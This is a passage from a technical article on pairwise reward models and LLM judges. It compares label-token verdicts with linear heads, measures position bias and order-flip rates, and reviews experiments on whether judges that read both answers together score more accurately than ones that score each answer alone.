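Without the second term, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training always rewards more confidence. With ε = 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used, the loss is lowest where sigmoid(d) = 0.9, or d is about 2.2, and rises as d increases further.

### Training over the whole vocabulary

The verdict uses only two tokens, but ordinary language-model training compares the correct label with the entire vocabulary. If the rater chose the first answer, the loss is −log p_A, which we can split into two parts:

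−log p_A = −log( p_A / (p_A + p_B) ) − log(p_A + p_B).

The first part is the binary loss of a joint classifier. The second part is small when the model is almost certain to produce one of the two labels, regardless of which.

Suppose the exponentials of all the other logits in the example add up to 2.2. Then p_A is 0.64, p_B is 0.19, and the other tokens have a combined probability of 0.17. The full loss is 0.45, of which 0.26 comes from the choice between "A" and "B" and 0.19 from the chance that the model writes something else. As the model learns to answer with a letter, the second part approaches zero and the full loss becomes nearly equal to the binary one.

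A developer can also restrict the head to the permitted labels during training, so that the loss covers only the choice between them. *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (2025) does this with the labels "true" and "false" when fine-tuning decoders to classify records of business processes.

### What the label vectors contribute

If a label-token judge computes the same function as a linear head, the two differ mainly in their initial weights. A new head usually starts with random weights, so its first verdicts are no better than chance. The label vectors come from pretraining, so a capable chat model prompted to pick the better response may give that response's letter a higher probability before training on any preference data.

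The starting weights also influence how the rest of the network changes. When the rater chose the first answer, training pushes the hidden state in the direction of w, by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of that choice. This direction is arbitrary at first if the weights start out random, but if w starts as u_A − u_B, the first updates push the hidden state towards states that already make the model write "A".

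These starting weights don't require a word-predicting head. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025), which studies an efficient fine-tuning method, replaces the head with a small classifier in both base and instruction-tuned models. In the base models, the classifier starts from random weights. In the instruction-tuned models, the prompt calls for a "Yes" or "No", and the classifier starts with the output vectors of those words. Before fine-tuning, it therefore gives the same probabilities as the original model would if restricted to those two words.

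Keeping the original head makes it easier to study how a model reaches its verdict. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) exists because the standard tools for this need a score for every token in the vocabulary, which a reward model with a single output doesn't produce. A label-token judge still scores every token, so the standard tools should work on it with little change.

Each label has to be a single token, so the sample code for Dong and colleagues' Llama 3 judge checks that "A" and "B" both are before using them. Many tokenizers also have different tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space in front, and the code has to look up whichever one appeared in training. Padding is a problem here too, because the code still has to find the position at which the model would write the label.

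### Experiments on the same data

Few experiments compare these methods under equal conditions. Lambert calls reward modelling relatively under-explored and notes that the many modifications of the standard loss have not led to a single best practice.

Razin and colleagues provide the closest comparison between a linear head and a label, though their models score each answer separately. They trained both versions from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each. The label version adds a question after the answer ("Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?") and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over models and, where a row covers several test sets, over those too.

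| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat data | 75.2 | 71.4 |
| Chat | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| Maths | Similar maths data | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 |

Neither version is consistently better. The linear version has a clear lead in two rows and the label version in one, although in that row the linear version is barely better than guessing. The differences can't be attributed to the head alone, because the training and the templates also differed. The linear version learned from the gap between two scores, while the label version learned to output "Yes" for each chosen answer and "No" for each rejected one, and there was an extra question in the template.

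Wang and colleagues compared a linear head with label tokens on 400,000 preference records, but their linear head scored each answer separately, while their label-token model read both answers together. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, the linear version did better on test data from the same source (69.3% against 66.8%), and the label version did better on RewardBench, which comes from a different source (80.0% against 74.1%). Because the models differed in both respects, it is unclear how much of either gap comes from the labels and how much from reading the answers together.

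Outside preference modeling, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that predicting a label token detected harmful content better than adding a new output head, and suggested that predicting a label makes better use of what the model learned in pretraining.

For joint models, the ablations by Yang and colleagues compare new heads with each other but not with label tokens. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare all three methods with the same data, starting model and joint template. A fairly simple test of whether the label vectors help would be to train the same decoder twice with the same template and binary loss, initializing the linear head randomly in one run and from u_A − u_B in the other. With plenty of data and a fully trainable network, the gap would probably be small. It could be larger with only a few thousand records, because the randomly initialized head would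 have to learn what its output means from those records alone.

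## Does the verdict depend on which answer comes first?

A joint model has to take one answer before the other, even when the order says nothing about quality. As before, f(x,a,b) is the log-odds that the first answer in the sequence, a, is the better one. A judge that ignores order satisfies

f(x,a,b) = −f(x,b,a)

for every prompt and every pair of answers. In terms of probabilities, a's chance of winning when a comes first and b's chance of winning when b comes first must add up to 1. Separate scores always meet this condition, because r(x,a) − r(x,b) changes sign when a and b trade places.

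For a joint model, we can split the output into a part that reverses when the answers swap and a part that doesn't:

q = [f(x,a,b) − f(x,b,a)] / 2

c = [f(x,a,b) + f(x,b,a)] / 2

The two parts add up to f(x,a,b). The first, q, is the model's preference between the answers. The second, c, is its *position bias* on this pair, which favours the first answer if c is positive and the second if negative. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split for models that score several candidates in one prompt, separating a candidate's average score over all orders from a residual that varies with the order.

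Suppose a model gives answer *a* log-odds of 1.2 over answer *b* when *a* comes first, and −0.4 when *a* comes second. Its preference for *a* regardless of order is q = (1.2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.4, and the amount it adds to whichever answer comes first is c = (1.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. Because c is larger than q, the first answer wins in both orders.

Swapping the answers flips the verdict whenever the bias c is larger in size than q. A bias of 0.8 flips every pair where q is smaller than 0.8 in size, but has no effect on the verdict where q is 3. The same model will flip more often on a test set with many close pairs, where q is small, so flip rates from different test sets are hard to compare.

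A causal decoder is likely to treat the two answers asymmetrically, because only the second can attend to the other. Position information and the different markers for the two candidates can also bias an encoder such as PairRM.

### Giving the model the same answer twice

The simplest test is to put one answer in both places. The condition then becomes f(x,a,a) = −f(x,a,a), so f must be zero and the model should return a probability of exactly one half. Any departure from one half is pure position bias. For example, an output of 0.62 means the model adds about 0.49 to the log-odds of the first answer. The test needs no human labels and takes only one pass per answer.

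A model can pass this test and still have a strong bias on real pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that its judges, which were prompted chat models, always called two identical answers a tie, yet most of them favoured the first position when the answers differed. Exact copies are easy to recognise, and a joint classifier might also learn to return one half for them without becoming less biased on other pairs. A harder test would use two answers that differ only in some trivial way, such as British and American spelling.

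### How often do verdicts flip?

To measure *order consistency*, a developer runs the model on every pair in both orders and calculates the share of pairs on which the same answer wins both times. The remaining pairs, apart from any ties, are flips. This measurement doesn't require human labels.

A small average bias can hide many flips, because a bias towards the first answer on some pairs can cancel a bias towards the second on others. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on pairwise comparisons from political science. In one study, the model's average bias, measured in probability, was 0.036 towards the second position. In another, it was 0.003 towards the first. The flip rates were almost the same, at 8.8% and 8.5%. Random variation between runs explains few of the flips, since JEV picked the same winner 98.6% of the time when given the same request again.

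Comparing accuracy in the two orders can mislead in the same way. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The model was right 54.7% of the time in one order and 54.1% in the other, but 44.1% of its verdicts flipped when the answers were swapped.

#### Models that return a verdict directly

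Few published flip rates seem to cover joint models that judge text without writing out their reasoning. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, come close. At ByteDance, they trained a model on 261,760 human comparisons to output "yes" or "no" when asked whether one response is better than another. They give its accuracy (in per cent) in each order, and after averaging the two:

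| Test data | One order | Other order | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 68.3 | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| From a different source | 74.4 | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| RewardBench | 89.5 | 90.2 | 91.0 |

These accuracies imply a minimum flip rate. When averaging corrects a wrong verdict from one order, the other order's verdict must have been right, so the pair flipped. In the first row, averaging gains 1.2 points over one order and 1.1 over the other. The two gains come from different pairs, so at least 2.3% of pairs flipped. The same calculation gives at least 3.9% for the second row and 2.3% for the third. The true rates are probably higher, because averaging can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one, which offsets some of the gains.

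For video, *AesRM* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict of UniRM, a general-purpose pairwise reward model, on 29.9% of the pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another. A model's flip rate on one test set is therefore a poor guide to its rate on other pairs.

#### Judges that write out their reasoning

Whitehouse and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. One kind reads both answers and names the better one, while the other reads a single answer and writes a score from 0 to 10. The second kind can't flip, but it can give both answers the same score, so the table shows the percentage of flips for the first kind and of ties for the second. JudgeBench is a set of 350 difficult pairs.

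| Judge | Training | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reads both answers | None | 44.1 | 37.4 |
| 8B, reads both answers | Each pair in one random order | 36.7 | 32.9 |
| 8B, reads both answers | Each pair in both orders | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| 8B, reads both answers | Both orders, with a reward for consistency | 28.7 | 26.0 |
| 70B, reads both answers | Each pair in both orders | 21.9 | 20.6 |
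| 8B, reads one answer | None | 25.1 | 26.9 |
| 8B, reads one answer | Trained on the same pairs | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| 70B, reads one answer | Trained on the same pairs | 13.7 | 16.6 |

The best joint judge still changed its verdict on about a fifth of the pairs when the order was swapped (the paper's text gives "up to 20%"), while the smaller of the two trained single-answer judges gave both answers the same score on about 9%. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that scoring answers singly does better on a strict measure, which counts a joint verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders. On PPE Correctness, the 70B judges reached 65.0% when reading one answer and 61.2% when reading both.

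Much of that gap comes from the measure. A user who runs the joint judge in a random order would get the right verdict 72.6% of the time, the average of its accuracies in the two orders. Breaking the single-answer judge's ties with a coin toss would give it an accuracy of 65.0 + 13.7/2, or about 71.9%. On JudgeBench, the same calculations give 70.8% for the joint judge and 68.3% for the single-answer judge. The joint judge is therefore no less accurate on average, although its verdicts are less stable. The single-answer judge's tie rate is also a poor guide to reward models that score answers separately with a numerical head, because their scores are hardly ever exactly equal.

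Results from prompted judges may not carry over to joint classifiers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared prompted judges with and without written reasoning and measured how much their judgments changed when the answers were swapped. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference, even when it increased the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives more weight to large changes, so the judges that wrote out their reasoning had more extreme reversals. This is plausibly because a written argument commits the judge to its conclusion, whereas a classifier's score can change only slightly, such as from 0.55 in one order to 0.48 in the other.

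Specialised training doesn't guarantee stability either. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the reasoning judge RRM-7B was 75.8% accurate on an instruction-following benchmark in the original order and 29.6% accurate with every pair reversed, so at least 46% of its verdicts must have changed.

Prompted chat models without such training are also sensitive to order. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertisements, found an average swap error of 31.4% across eight judges, and 24.4% for the most stable one. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5's verdicts in the two orders agreed on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question. Both papers let the judges declare ties, and *mimeo* warns that this changes the agreement expected by chance. A judge choosing at random between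 only two verdicts would agree with itself half the time.

### What training can do

Shuffling the answers is the easiest remedy, and joint training needs it anyway. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers in each training pair, and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes the same step as a measure against position bias.

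Shuffling does not guarantee that a network is unbiased on individual pairs. If the network can add one constant to all its outputs, then at the lowest loss, the average probability it gives to the first answer equals the share of training pairs in which the first answer won. Shuffling makes that share about one half, which removes the average bias on data like the training data. However, a bias of +0.8 on one pair and −0.8 on another would also average to zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the output of joint classifiers as still highly asymmetric after shuffled training.

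Training on both orders goes further, since the network sees each pair twice, with opposite targets. If it fitted all the targets perfectly, it would be consistent on every training pair. It could still be inconsistent on new pairs, as *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2020) points out for classifiers in general. Using both orders also doubles the amount of training data. In the experiments by Whitehouse and colleagues, using both orders instead of one left the flip rate unchanged on PPE Correctness and lowered it by five points on JudgeBench, a difference of only about 18 pairs.

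A developer can also penalise inconsistency directly. Xu and colleagues put both orders in the same batch and add this term to the loss, with a weight of 0.1:

(p1 − p2)²,

where p1 is the probability that a wins when a comes first, and p2 the probability that a wins when a comes second. In the earlier example p1 is 0.769 and p2 is 0.401, so the penalty is 0.135 before weighting. They keep the weight small on purpose, to preserve some difference between the positions. Their model's accuracy on data from a different source still differed by 3.9 points between the orders.

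The penalty can't replace the main loss, because a model that returned one half for every pair would incur no penalty. Frohmann and colleagues make the same point about their own version, which penalises the variance of a candidate's score across orders. To measure the effect of such a penalty, they trained models, starting from Qwen3-4B, to score several responses in one prompt. They then checked how often reordering the responses changed the pair that the scores would select as "chosen" and "rejected" for further training.

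| Method | Selected pair changed (%) | Quality of the top response (nDCG@1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 87.7 | 0.655 |
| Training on one order | 86.9 | 0.684 |
| Training on shuffled orders | 70.7 | 0.696 |
| Shuffled orders with a penalty | 66.1 | 0.701 |
| No training, average of ten orders | 63.6 | 0.716 |

These rates are much higher than those for two answers because the selection counts as changed if either member of the pair changes. The penalty helped, but most selections still depended on the order. The penalty roughly doubles the compute for each training step and adds none when the model is used. Averaging ten orders did slightly better without any training, but it takes ten times the compute whenever the model is used.

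Whitehouse and colleagues tried a similar idea in reinforcement learning, rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders. On PPE Correctness, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, while accuracy in the first order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%.

### Averaging the two orders

Running the trained model in both orders and averaging the results removes the asymmetry exactly. The code for Dong and colleagues' Llama 3 judge averages the probabilities p1 and p2. Jiang and colleagues' PairRM uses log-odds instead. To rank candidates, it subtracts its output for (b,a) from its output for (a,b), which is the same as adding a's log-odds in the two orders.

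For the pair with log-odds of 1.2 and −0.4, the two rules give:

- average of the probabilities: (0.769 + 0.401) / 2 = 0.585
- average of the log-odds: sigmoid((1.2 − 0.4) / 2) = sigmoid(0.4) = 0.599

Both rules choose a, and with two orders they always agree on the winner. To see why, let u and v be a's log-odds in the two orders, so that p1 = sigmoid(u) and p2 = sigmoid(v). The sigmoid always increases, and 1 − sigmoid(v) = sigmoid(−v). Each of these lines is therefore true exactly when the next one is:

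p1 + p2 > 1

p1 > 1 − p2

sigmoid(u) > sigmoid(−v)

u > −v

u + v > 0

The first line means that the average probability is above one half, and the last line means that the average log-odds are above zero. Replacing ">" with "=" shows that the two averages also give ties in the same cases.

The rules differ only in confidence. Averaging the log-odds removes c completely and leaves q. Averaging the probabilities gives a result closer to one half, especially when the bias is large. With log-odds of 5 and −4, averaging the log-odds gives 0.622 and averaging the probabilities gives 0.506. Averaging the log-odds makes sense if the bias is a fixed amount added to them, while averaging the probabilities treats disagreement between the orders as a reason for doubt. A developer who needs accurate probabilities can check both results against human choices held out from training.

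The proof covers only two verdicts. With three, averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities can give different winners. For example, log-odds of 4, −1 and −1.5 have a positive average, but the corresponding probabilities average 0.478, which is below 0.5. The choice of rule therefore matters when averaging over several models or repeated runs as well as over the two orders.

*Joint Consistency* (2026) combines the two orders differently, using what we can write as sigmoid(p1 + p2 − 1). This picks the same winner again, but the output always lies between 0.27 and 0.73 because p1 + p2 − 1 lies between −1 and 1. For the example, it gives 0.542. The paper uses these verdicts to choose among several solutions to a maths problem, and using one order instead of both changed the final accuracy by only 0.22 points. Each choice draws on many comparisons, so a few flipped verdicts may not change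 it.

Averaging also guarantees a probability of one half for identical answers, which Xu and colleagues list among its advantages. The result is exactly one half only if the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1; if the model gives some probability to other words, it is slightly lower. Averaging also makes the identical-answers test useless on the averaged output, since even a model that always picks the first answer would pass. A developer should run the test on each order separately. In normal use, the developer should also keep both outputs, because a large gap between them means the verdict depends mostly on position.

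Correcting for order requires a second pass for every pair, in which a causal decoder can reuse only its computations for the prompt. The correction usually improves accuracy only slightly. In *LCES* (2025), where language models compared student essays, it raised Mistral-7B's agreement with human grades from 0.510 to 0.536 on a dataset where the model had changed its verdict on 51.4% of pairs when the essays were swapped. GPT-4o-mini's agreement on the same dataset fell from 0.664 to 0.658.

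### Building the symmetry in

A developer can also make the subtraction part of the model. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), the network reads both orders and returns a number S for each, and the verdict is

f(x,a,b) = S(x,a,b) − S(x,b,a).

Swapping a and b reverses the sign whatever S is, so the condition holds for every pair, including pairs unlike the training data. The subtraction is part of training, so training improves the same quantity that the developer will use later. If S contains a bonus for the first position, the subtraction removes it before the loss is computed. This design needs two passes per pair in both training and use.

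Zhang and colleagues get exact symmetry from one pass per answer. Their model reads each answer separately, with the prompt, and turns it into a vector. In the simplest case the vectors have two entries, (a1, a2) and (b1, b2), and the log-odds are

a1·b2 − a2·b1.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, and two identical answers give zero. If the second entry is always 1, the formula becomes a1 − b1, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Longer vectors add up several terms of this kind and can also represent circular preferences. But attention never runs between the two answers, so the model can't read them side by side, which was the original reason for joint models.

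Changes to attention involve a similar trade-off. Frohmann and colleagues describe language models that restrict attention between candidates, which makes the result of a single pass independent of candidate order. They note that the restriction also removes some of the information that a shared prompt should provide.

Exact symmetry can also save computation when there are many candidates. *The Expando-Mono-Duo Design Pattern for Text Ranking with Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2021) introduced duoT5, a search model that reads a query and two documents and outputs "true" if the first is more relevant. In *Sparse Pairwise Re-ranking with Pre-trained Transformers*, Gienapp, Fröbe and colleagues (2022) note that duoT5 has no built-in symmetry, so the standard procedure runs every pair in both orders, which takes 2,450 passes for 50 documents. SortNet, an older ranking model with guaranteed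 symmetry, can skip half of its comparisons.

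## Do joint models judge more accurately than models that score each answer alone?

In experiments, joint models have been between zero and about ten percentage points more accurate than models that score each answer alone. The gap tends to be smallest in experiments that changed little besides the input. Where it is larger, the joint model usually also had a different head, loss or learning rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from reading the answers together.

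### When little changes besides the input

Ye and colleagues ran the cleanest test. They trained a separate-scoring model and a joint model from the same base, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on the same human choices, and report one batch size and one peak learning rate for both. Both models had a small, randomly initialised MLP in place of the word-predicting head. The experiment used about 120,000 preference records for creative writing and 50,000 each for maths and code. The table gives accuracy in per cent. It also includes GPT-4o, which they prompted without further training, and their own model Con-J, which reads both answers and writes its verdict with reasons.

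| Judge | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Separate scores | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Joint, one number | 69.2 | 84.6 | 69.6 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

The joint model was 0.2 points behind in two fields and 0.2 ahead in the third, and Ye and colleagues found no significant difference. They note that an earlier paper, *LLM-BLENDER*, had suggested that reading the answers together improves scoring. A network could minimise the joint loss, as Ye and colleagues print it, by always favouring the first answer. The accuracies show that the better answer did not always come first in both training and testing, because the joint model would then have scored close to 100%.

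The result has limits. The experiment is hard to repeat because the datasets are commercial. The test pairs came from the same collections as the training pairs, so the table can't show which model performs better on unfamiliar data. Two long answers and a prompt would also reach the 4,096-token maximum sooner than one answer and a prompt.

Zhao and colleagues found a small gain from joint scoring. Their joint model picked the summary that people preferred in 73.23% of pairs, against 71.34% for their separate scorer. Both models started from the 11-billion-parameter T5 and were trained on the same human choices. The gain can't come from keeping the word-predicting head, because both models kept it: the joint model answered "A" or "B", and the separate scorer answered "Good" or "Bad".

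The gap may come partly from the "Good" and "Bad" labels. Suppose people rank three summaries as best, middling and worst, and the data pair the best with the middling and the middling with the worst. The middling summary loses the first comparison and wins the second, so the separate scorer trains on it once with the target "Bad" and once with "Good". The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this conflict because it only requires the middling summary to score between the other two. A separate scorer with that loss might have closed some of the gap. Zhao and colleagues mention that both their models were about as accurate as a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the earlier project that collected the data.

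They also chose the training checkpoint by its accuracy on the validation data, then reported accuracy on those same data, which makes both figures slightly too high. This needn't favour either model, but the gap between them is only 1.9 points, so a separate test set would have been reassuring.

For images and videos, Yang and colleagues found that joint scoring beat separate scoring by 2.1 points with one base model and 10.8 with another, though they used a different loss for each kind of scoring. It seems the benefit of joint scoring can vary widely between base models.

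### When the head and the training change too

Dong and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same mixture of open datasets, then tested them on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better answer in each pair. The pairs fall into four categories. The first row below is Llama 3 with a prompt and no preference training.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
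|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Separate scores | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Joint | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

The separate scorer has an unweighted average of 84.7% across the four categories, and the joint model has 87.1%. Reasoning, which here means maths and code, accounts for about 2.1 of the 2.5 points of difference. The joint model's error rate on reasoning was 5.3%, compared with 13.6% for the separate scorer. In each of the other categories, the two models were within two points. Dong and colleagues call them comparable except on reasoning.

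The two models differed in more than their input. The separate scorer had a new linear head, whereas the joint model kept Llama 3's word-predicting head and learned to write "A" or "B". The joint model's learning rate was 2.5 times as high (5 × 10⁻⁶ against 2 × 10⁻⁶). Its batch size was 128, against 512 for the separate scorer, but each of the 128 items was a block of 3,072 tokens that could hold several training examples, so the real difference may be smaller. If a prompt with its two answers averaged 768 tokens, 128 full blocks would contain 512 pairs.

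The joint model in *GRAM* also differed in both input and output head from the model that scored each answer alone. Wang and colleagues found the joint model 5.9 points more accurate on RewardBench but 2.5 points less accurate on test data from the same source as the training data. The 2.5-point gap is less certain because that test had only 1,000 pairs, which gives each model's accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain the joint model's lead there.

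Wang and colleagues think the joint model generalises better because its training task is harder. It reads an instruction and two answers in one sequence, and this more varied input is harder to overfit. A separate scorer that starts from a capable language model can more easily fit the training choices, including their quirks. This would account for both results, but the experiment doesn't test it against other explanations, such as the retained head.

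Part of the RewardBench gap may also come from Wang and colleagues running the joint model in both orders and averaging the results. Xu and colleagues found that averaging alone added 0.8 to 1.5 points on the same benchmark. Changes to the training raised accuracy nearly as much as the switch to a joint model. When Wang and colleagues first trained the joint model to generate pairs of answers without preference labels, and then added label smoothing, its RewardBench accuracy rose by another 5.1 points.

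A more recent comparison by the same group had a similar result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a separate scorer and a joint judge from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the same labelled preferences. The joint judge was significantly better on two benchmarks of answer pairs, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But the training data included people's written explanations of their choices, and the joint judge learned to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A scorer that outputs only a number cannot use those explanations. The joint judge's advantage could therefore come from the explanations or the written reasoning as much as from seeing both answers.

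Gains of this size can also occur without joint reading. Zhang and colleagues built a model that turns each answer into a vector separately and then combines the vectors. They trained it and a Bradley-Terry model on the same roughly 80,000 pairs and compared the two on RewardBench. With Gemma 2B as the base, their model averaged 82.3% and the Bradley-Terry model 74.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 91.9% and 90.6%. A gain of seven points over one Bradley-Terry baseline is therefore weak evidence that joint reading caused the gain, especially if the baseline model is small.

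### Why would reasoning benefit most?

The 8.3-point gain on reasoning in Dong and colleagues' experiment has at least three possible causes: the direct comparison, the retained head and the training settings.

Direct comparison can make errors easier to find. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and both answers split the problem into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4. One gets 340 + 68 = 408, the other 340 + 58 = 398. A model that scores each answer alone has to detect the wrong product without the other answer for comparison. A joint model can find the one place where the two answers disagree and use that difference to judge them. It can also use the fact that at most one of two different results is right, so strong evidence for one answer is evidence against the other. These advantages are smaller in chat, where both answers may be acceptable and differ in dozens of ways.

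This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, however. Ye and colleagues' joint model could also compare solutions, but it did only about as well as the separate scorer, 0.2 points worse on maths and 0.2 points better on code.

The second possible explanation is the retained head. When prompted, Llama 3 already picked the better answer in 73.5% of the reasoning pairs, and a joint model that keeps the same head starts training with some of that ability. But the prompted model did almost as well on safety (71.3%), where the joint model's advantage over the separate scorer was only 1.9 points, much smaller than on reasoning.

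Keeping the word-predicting head doesn't seem, by itself, to improve judgments of reasoning. Razin and colleagues compared models that all scored answers separately. After training on chat, those that kept the word-predicting head judged maths and code no better than those with a linear head, and after training on maths they did worse on a different maths benchmark.

One study found no gain from joint reading without the retained head, and another found none from the retained head without joint reading. The two may still help when combined. A chat model has probably seen many requests to compare option A with option B, and what it learned from them is most useful when the input looks like such a request and the output is the letter that would answer it. Replacing the head removes the learned step of producing that letter, and a template with one answer gives the model nothing to compare.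 This explanation would fit the results of Dong and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Razin and colleagues, but those experiments used different base models, data and tests, so the fit could be a coincidence.

The training settings are another possible explanation, and perhaps the hardest to rule out. A learning rate that suits a pretrained head may be too low for a new one, in which case the separate scorer was undertrained. Dong and colleagues don't report trying other settings for either model. Ye and colleagues show that the training method can matter a lot even when the input and the head stay the same. A version of Con-J trained only to imitate correct written judgments reached 64.2% on maths, hardly better than the untrained model's 63.4%. The full method, which also trains the model to prefer correct judgments over incorrect ones, reached 85.0%.

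Training four models on the same data, with the learning rate tuned for each, would separate these causes. Two would read the answers together and two would read them separately, and each pair would have one model with a new head and one with label tokens. If only the joint model with label tokens did better on reasoning, the gain would come from combining joint input with label tokens. If both joint models did better, direct comparison would be enough to explain the gain.

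### Does it help more when the answers are alike?

Jiang and colleagues proposed joint reading because answers from good models can differ in small ways, so its advantage should grow as the answers become more similar. Their experiments offer some support, but all of them compare joint reading with rerankers that also differ in other ways.

The main experiment compared a joint ranker with two rankers that score each output separately. All three were trained to order the outputs of 11 language models, using labels from BARTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. ChatGPT then compared every pair of outputs for each of the 5,000 test prompts, and its verdicts determined the target ranking. The joint ranker's correlation with that ranking was 46.98, where 100 is perfect agreement, compared with 41.13 for SummaReranker, the better of the separate scorers, and 38.49 for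 BARTScore itself.

The joint ranker was also better at finding a single good answer. ChatGPT ranked its choices 3.20 on average, compared with 3.50 for SimCLS and 3.66 for SummaReranker, which both score answers separately. But SummaReranker's choices matched or beat the outputs of Vicuna, one of the strongest of the 11 models, slightly more often than the joint ranker's did (55.6% of the time against 54.8%).

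This experiment used no human judgments in training or testing, so it shows only that the joint ranker came closer to ChatGPT's preferences. The models also had different heads. The joint ranker used a five-layer MLP, while SummaReranker uses a mixture of experts, which combines the outputs of several small networks. The joint ranker also used far more computation because it compared all pairs in both orders, which takes 110 passes for 11 candidates. A separate scorer needs 11.

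The evidence about similar answers comes from three older tasks, on which Jiang and colleagues trained the same kinds of ranker. Joint reading barely mattered on news summaries by a model called PEGASUS, where SummaReranker's choices scored 47.16 on ROUGE-1, a word-overlap measure, and the joint ranker's scored 47.39. On translation from Chinese, the translation model's default output scored 19.29 on BLEU, a similar measure, which SummaReranker raised only to 19.40 and the joint ranker to 20.47. When the task was to write one sentence from a few given words, SummaReranker's choices were worse than the default output, and the joint ranker's were better.

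Jiang and colleagues suggest that length is the reason. The reference summaries average 70 words, the translations 31 and the single sentences 13, and shorter candidates from one model tend to be more alike, which makes them harder to tell apart one at a time. That is plausible, but SummaReranker was designed for summaries, so it may have done badly on the other tasks for reasons unrelated to length. The extra passes don't explain much of the difference in translation, because a procedure with fewer passes, which keeps the best candidate so far and compares it with each remaining one in turn, still reached 20.36.

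The joint ranker was also more accurate when the candidates' true ranks were further apart, and it gave the same verdict more often when their order was swapped. Joint reading may make close pairs easier to judge than separate scoring does, but they are still harder than pairs far apart in quality.

### Can a small joint model match a large separate scorer?

PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters, and LLM-Blender presents it as matching much larger models. The closest comparison is with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter model that scores each answer alone, on three tests of agreement with preference labels.

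| Test | PairRM (0.4B) | UltraRM (13B) | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J pairs, overall | 59.05 | 59.85 | 61.9 |
| HHH-Alignment | 84.62 | 83.71 | 88.69 |
| MT-Bench human judgments | 59 | 56 | 63.87 |

UltraRM's overall score on the first test may be a copying error, since it is identical to its score in one of the eight categories, language-processing tasks. The unweighted average of the eight categories is 57.0% for UltraRM and 58.1% for PairRM. These averages could differ from the true overall scores if the categories differ in size, but they suggest that PairRM did at least as well as UltraRM. PairRM was ahead in five categories and UltraRM in two, creative writing and functional writing.

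This is an impressive result for a model one thirtieth the size, but it is weak evidence about joint reading. PairRM is built on a bidirectional encoder and UltraRM on a Llama 2 decoder, and the two were trained on different data. SteamSHP, which also reads both answers and has about twice as many parameters as PairRM, scored 40.6% on the same Auto-J pairs, 18 points below PairRM. That gap is larger than any difference between joint and separate scoring in the controlled experiments.

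UltraRM is also an old baseline. Dong and colleagues included it in their RewardBench comparison, where it scored 62.4% on reasoning, 24 points below their own model, which scores each answer alone. They credit a stronger base model and more data on safety and reasoning. Their model had fewer parameters than UltraRM, so a smaller model can outscore a larger one without reading the answers together.

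### Does higher accuracy produce better language models?

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs mostly because of its effect on training. Zhao and colleagues tested this effect by using each of their judges to train a summariser with 770 million parameters. For every post, the summariser wrote eight candidate summaries, the judge sorted them into better and worse, and training raised the probability of the better ones relative to the worse.

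Crowd workers compared the resulting summaries with those of an earlier 6-billion-parameter RLHF model. They preferred the summariser trained with the joint judge in 66% of comparisons, which was statistically significant, and the one trained with the separate scorer in 56%, which was not. This is the best direct evidence from human raters that a joint judge can train a better model, but the raters never compared the two summarisers with each other. If each comparison used 100 posts, as another human evaluation in the same paper by Zhao and colleagues did, the ten-point difference would be about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

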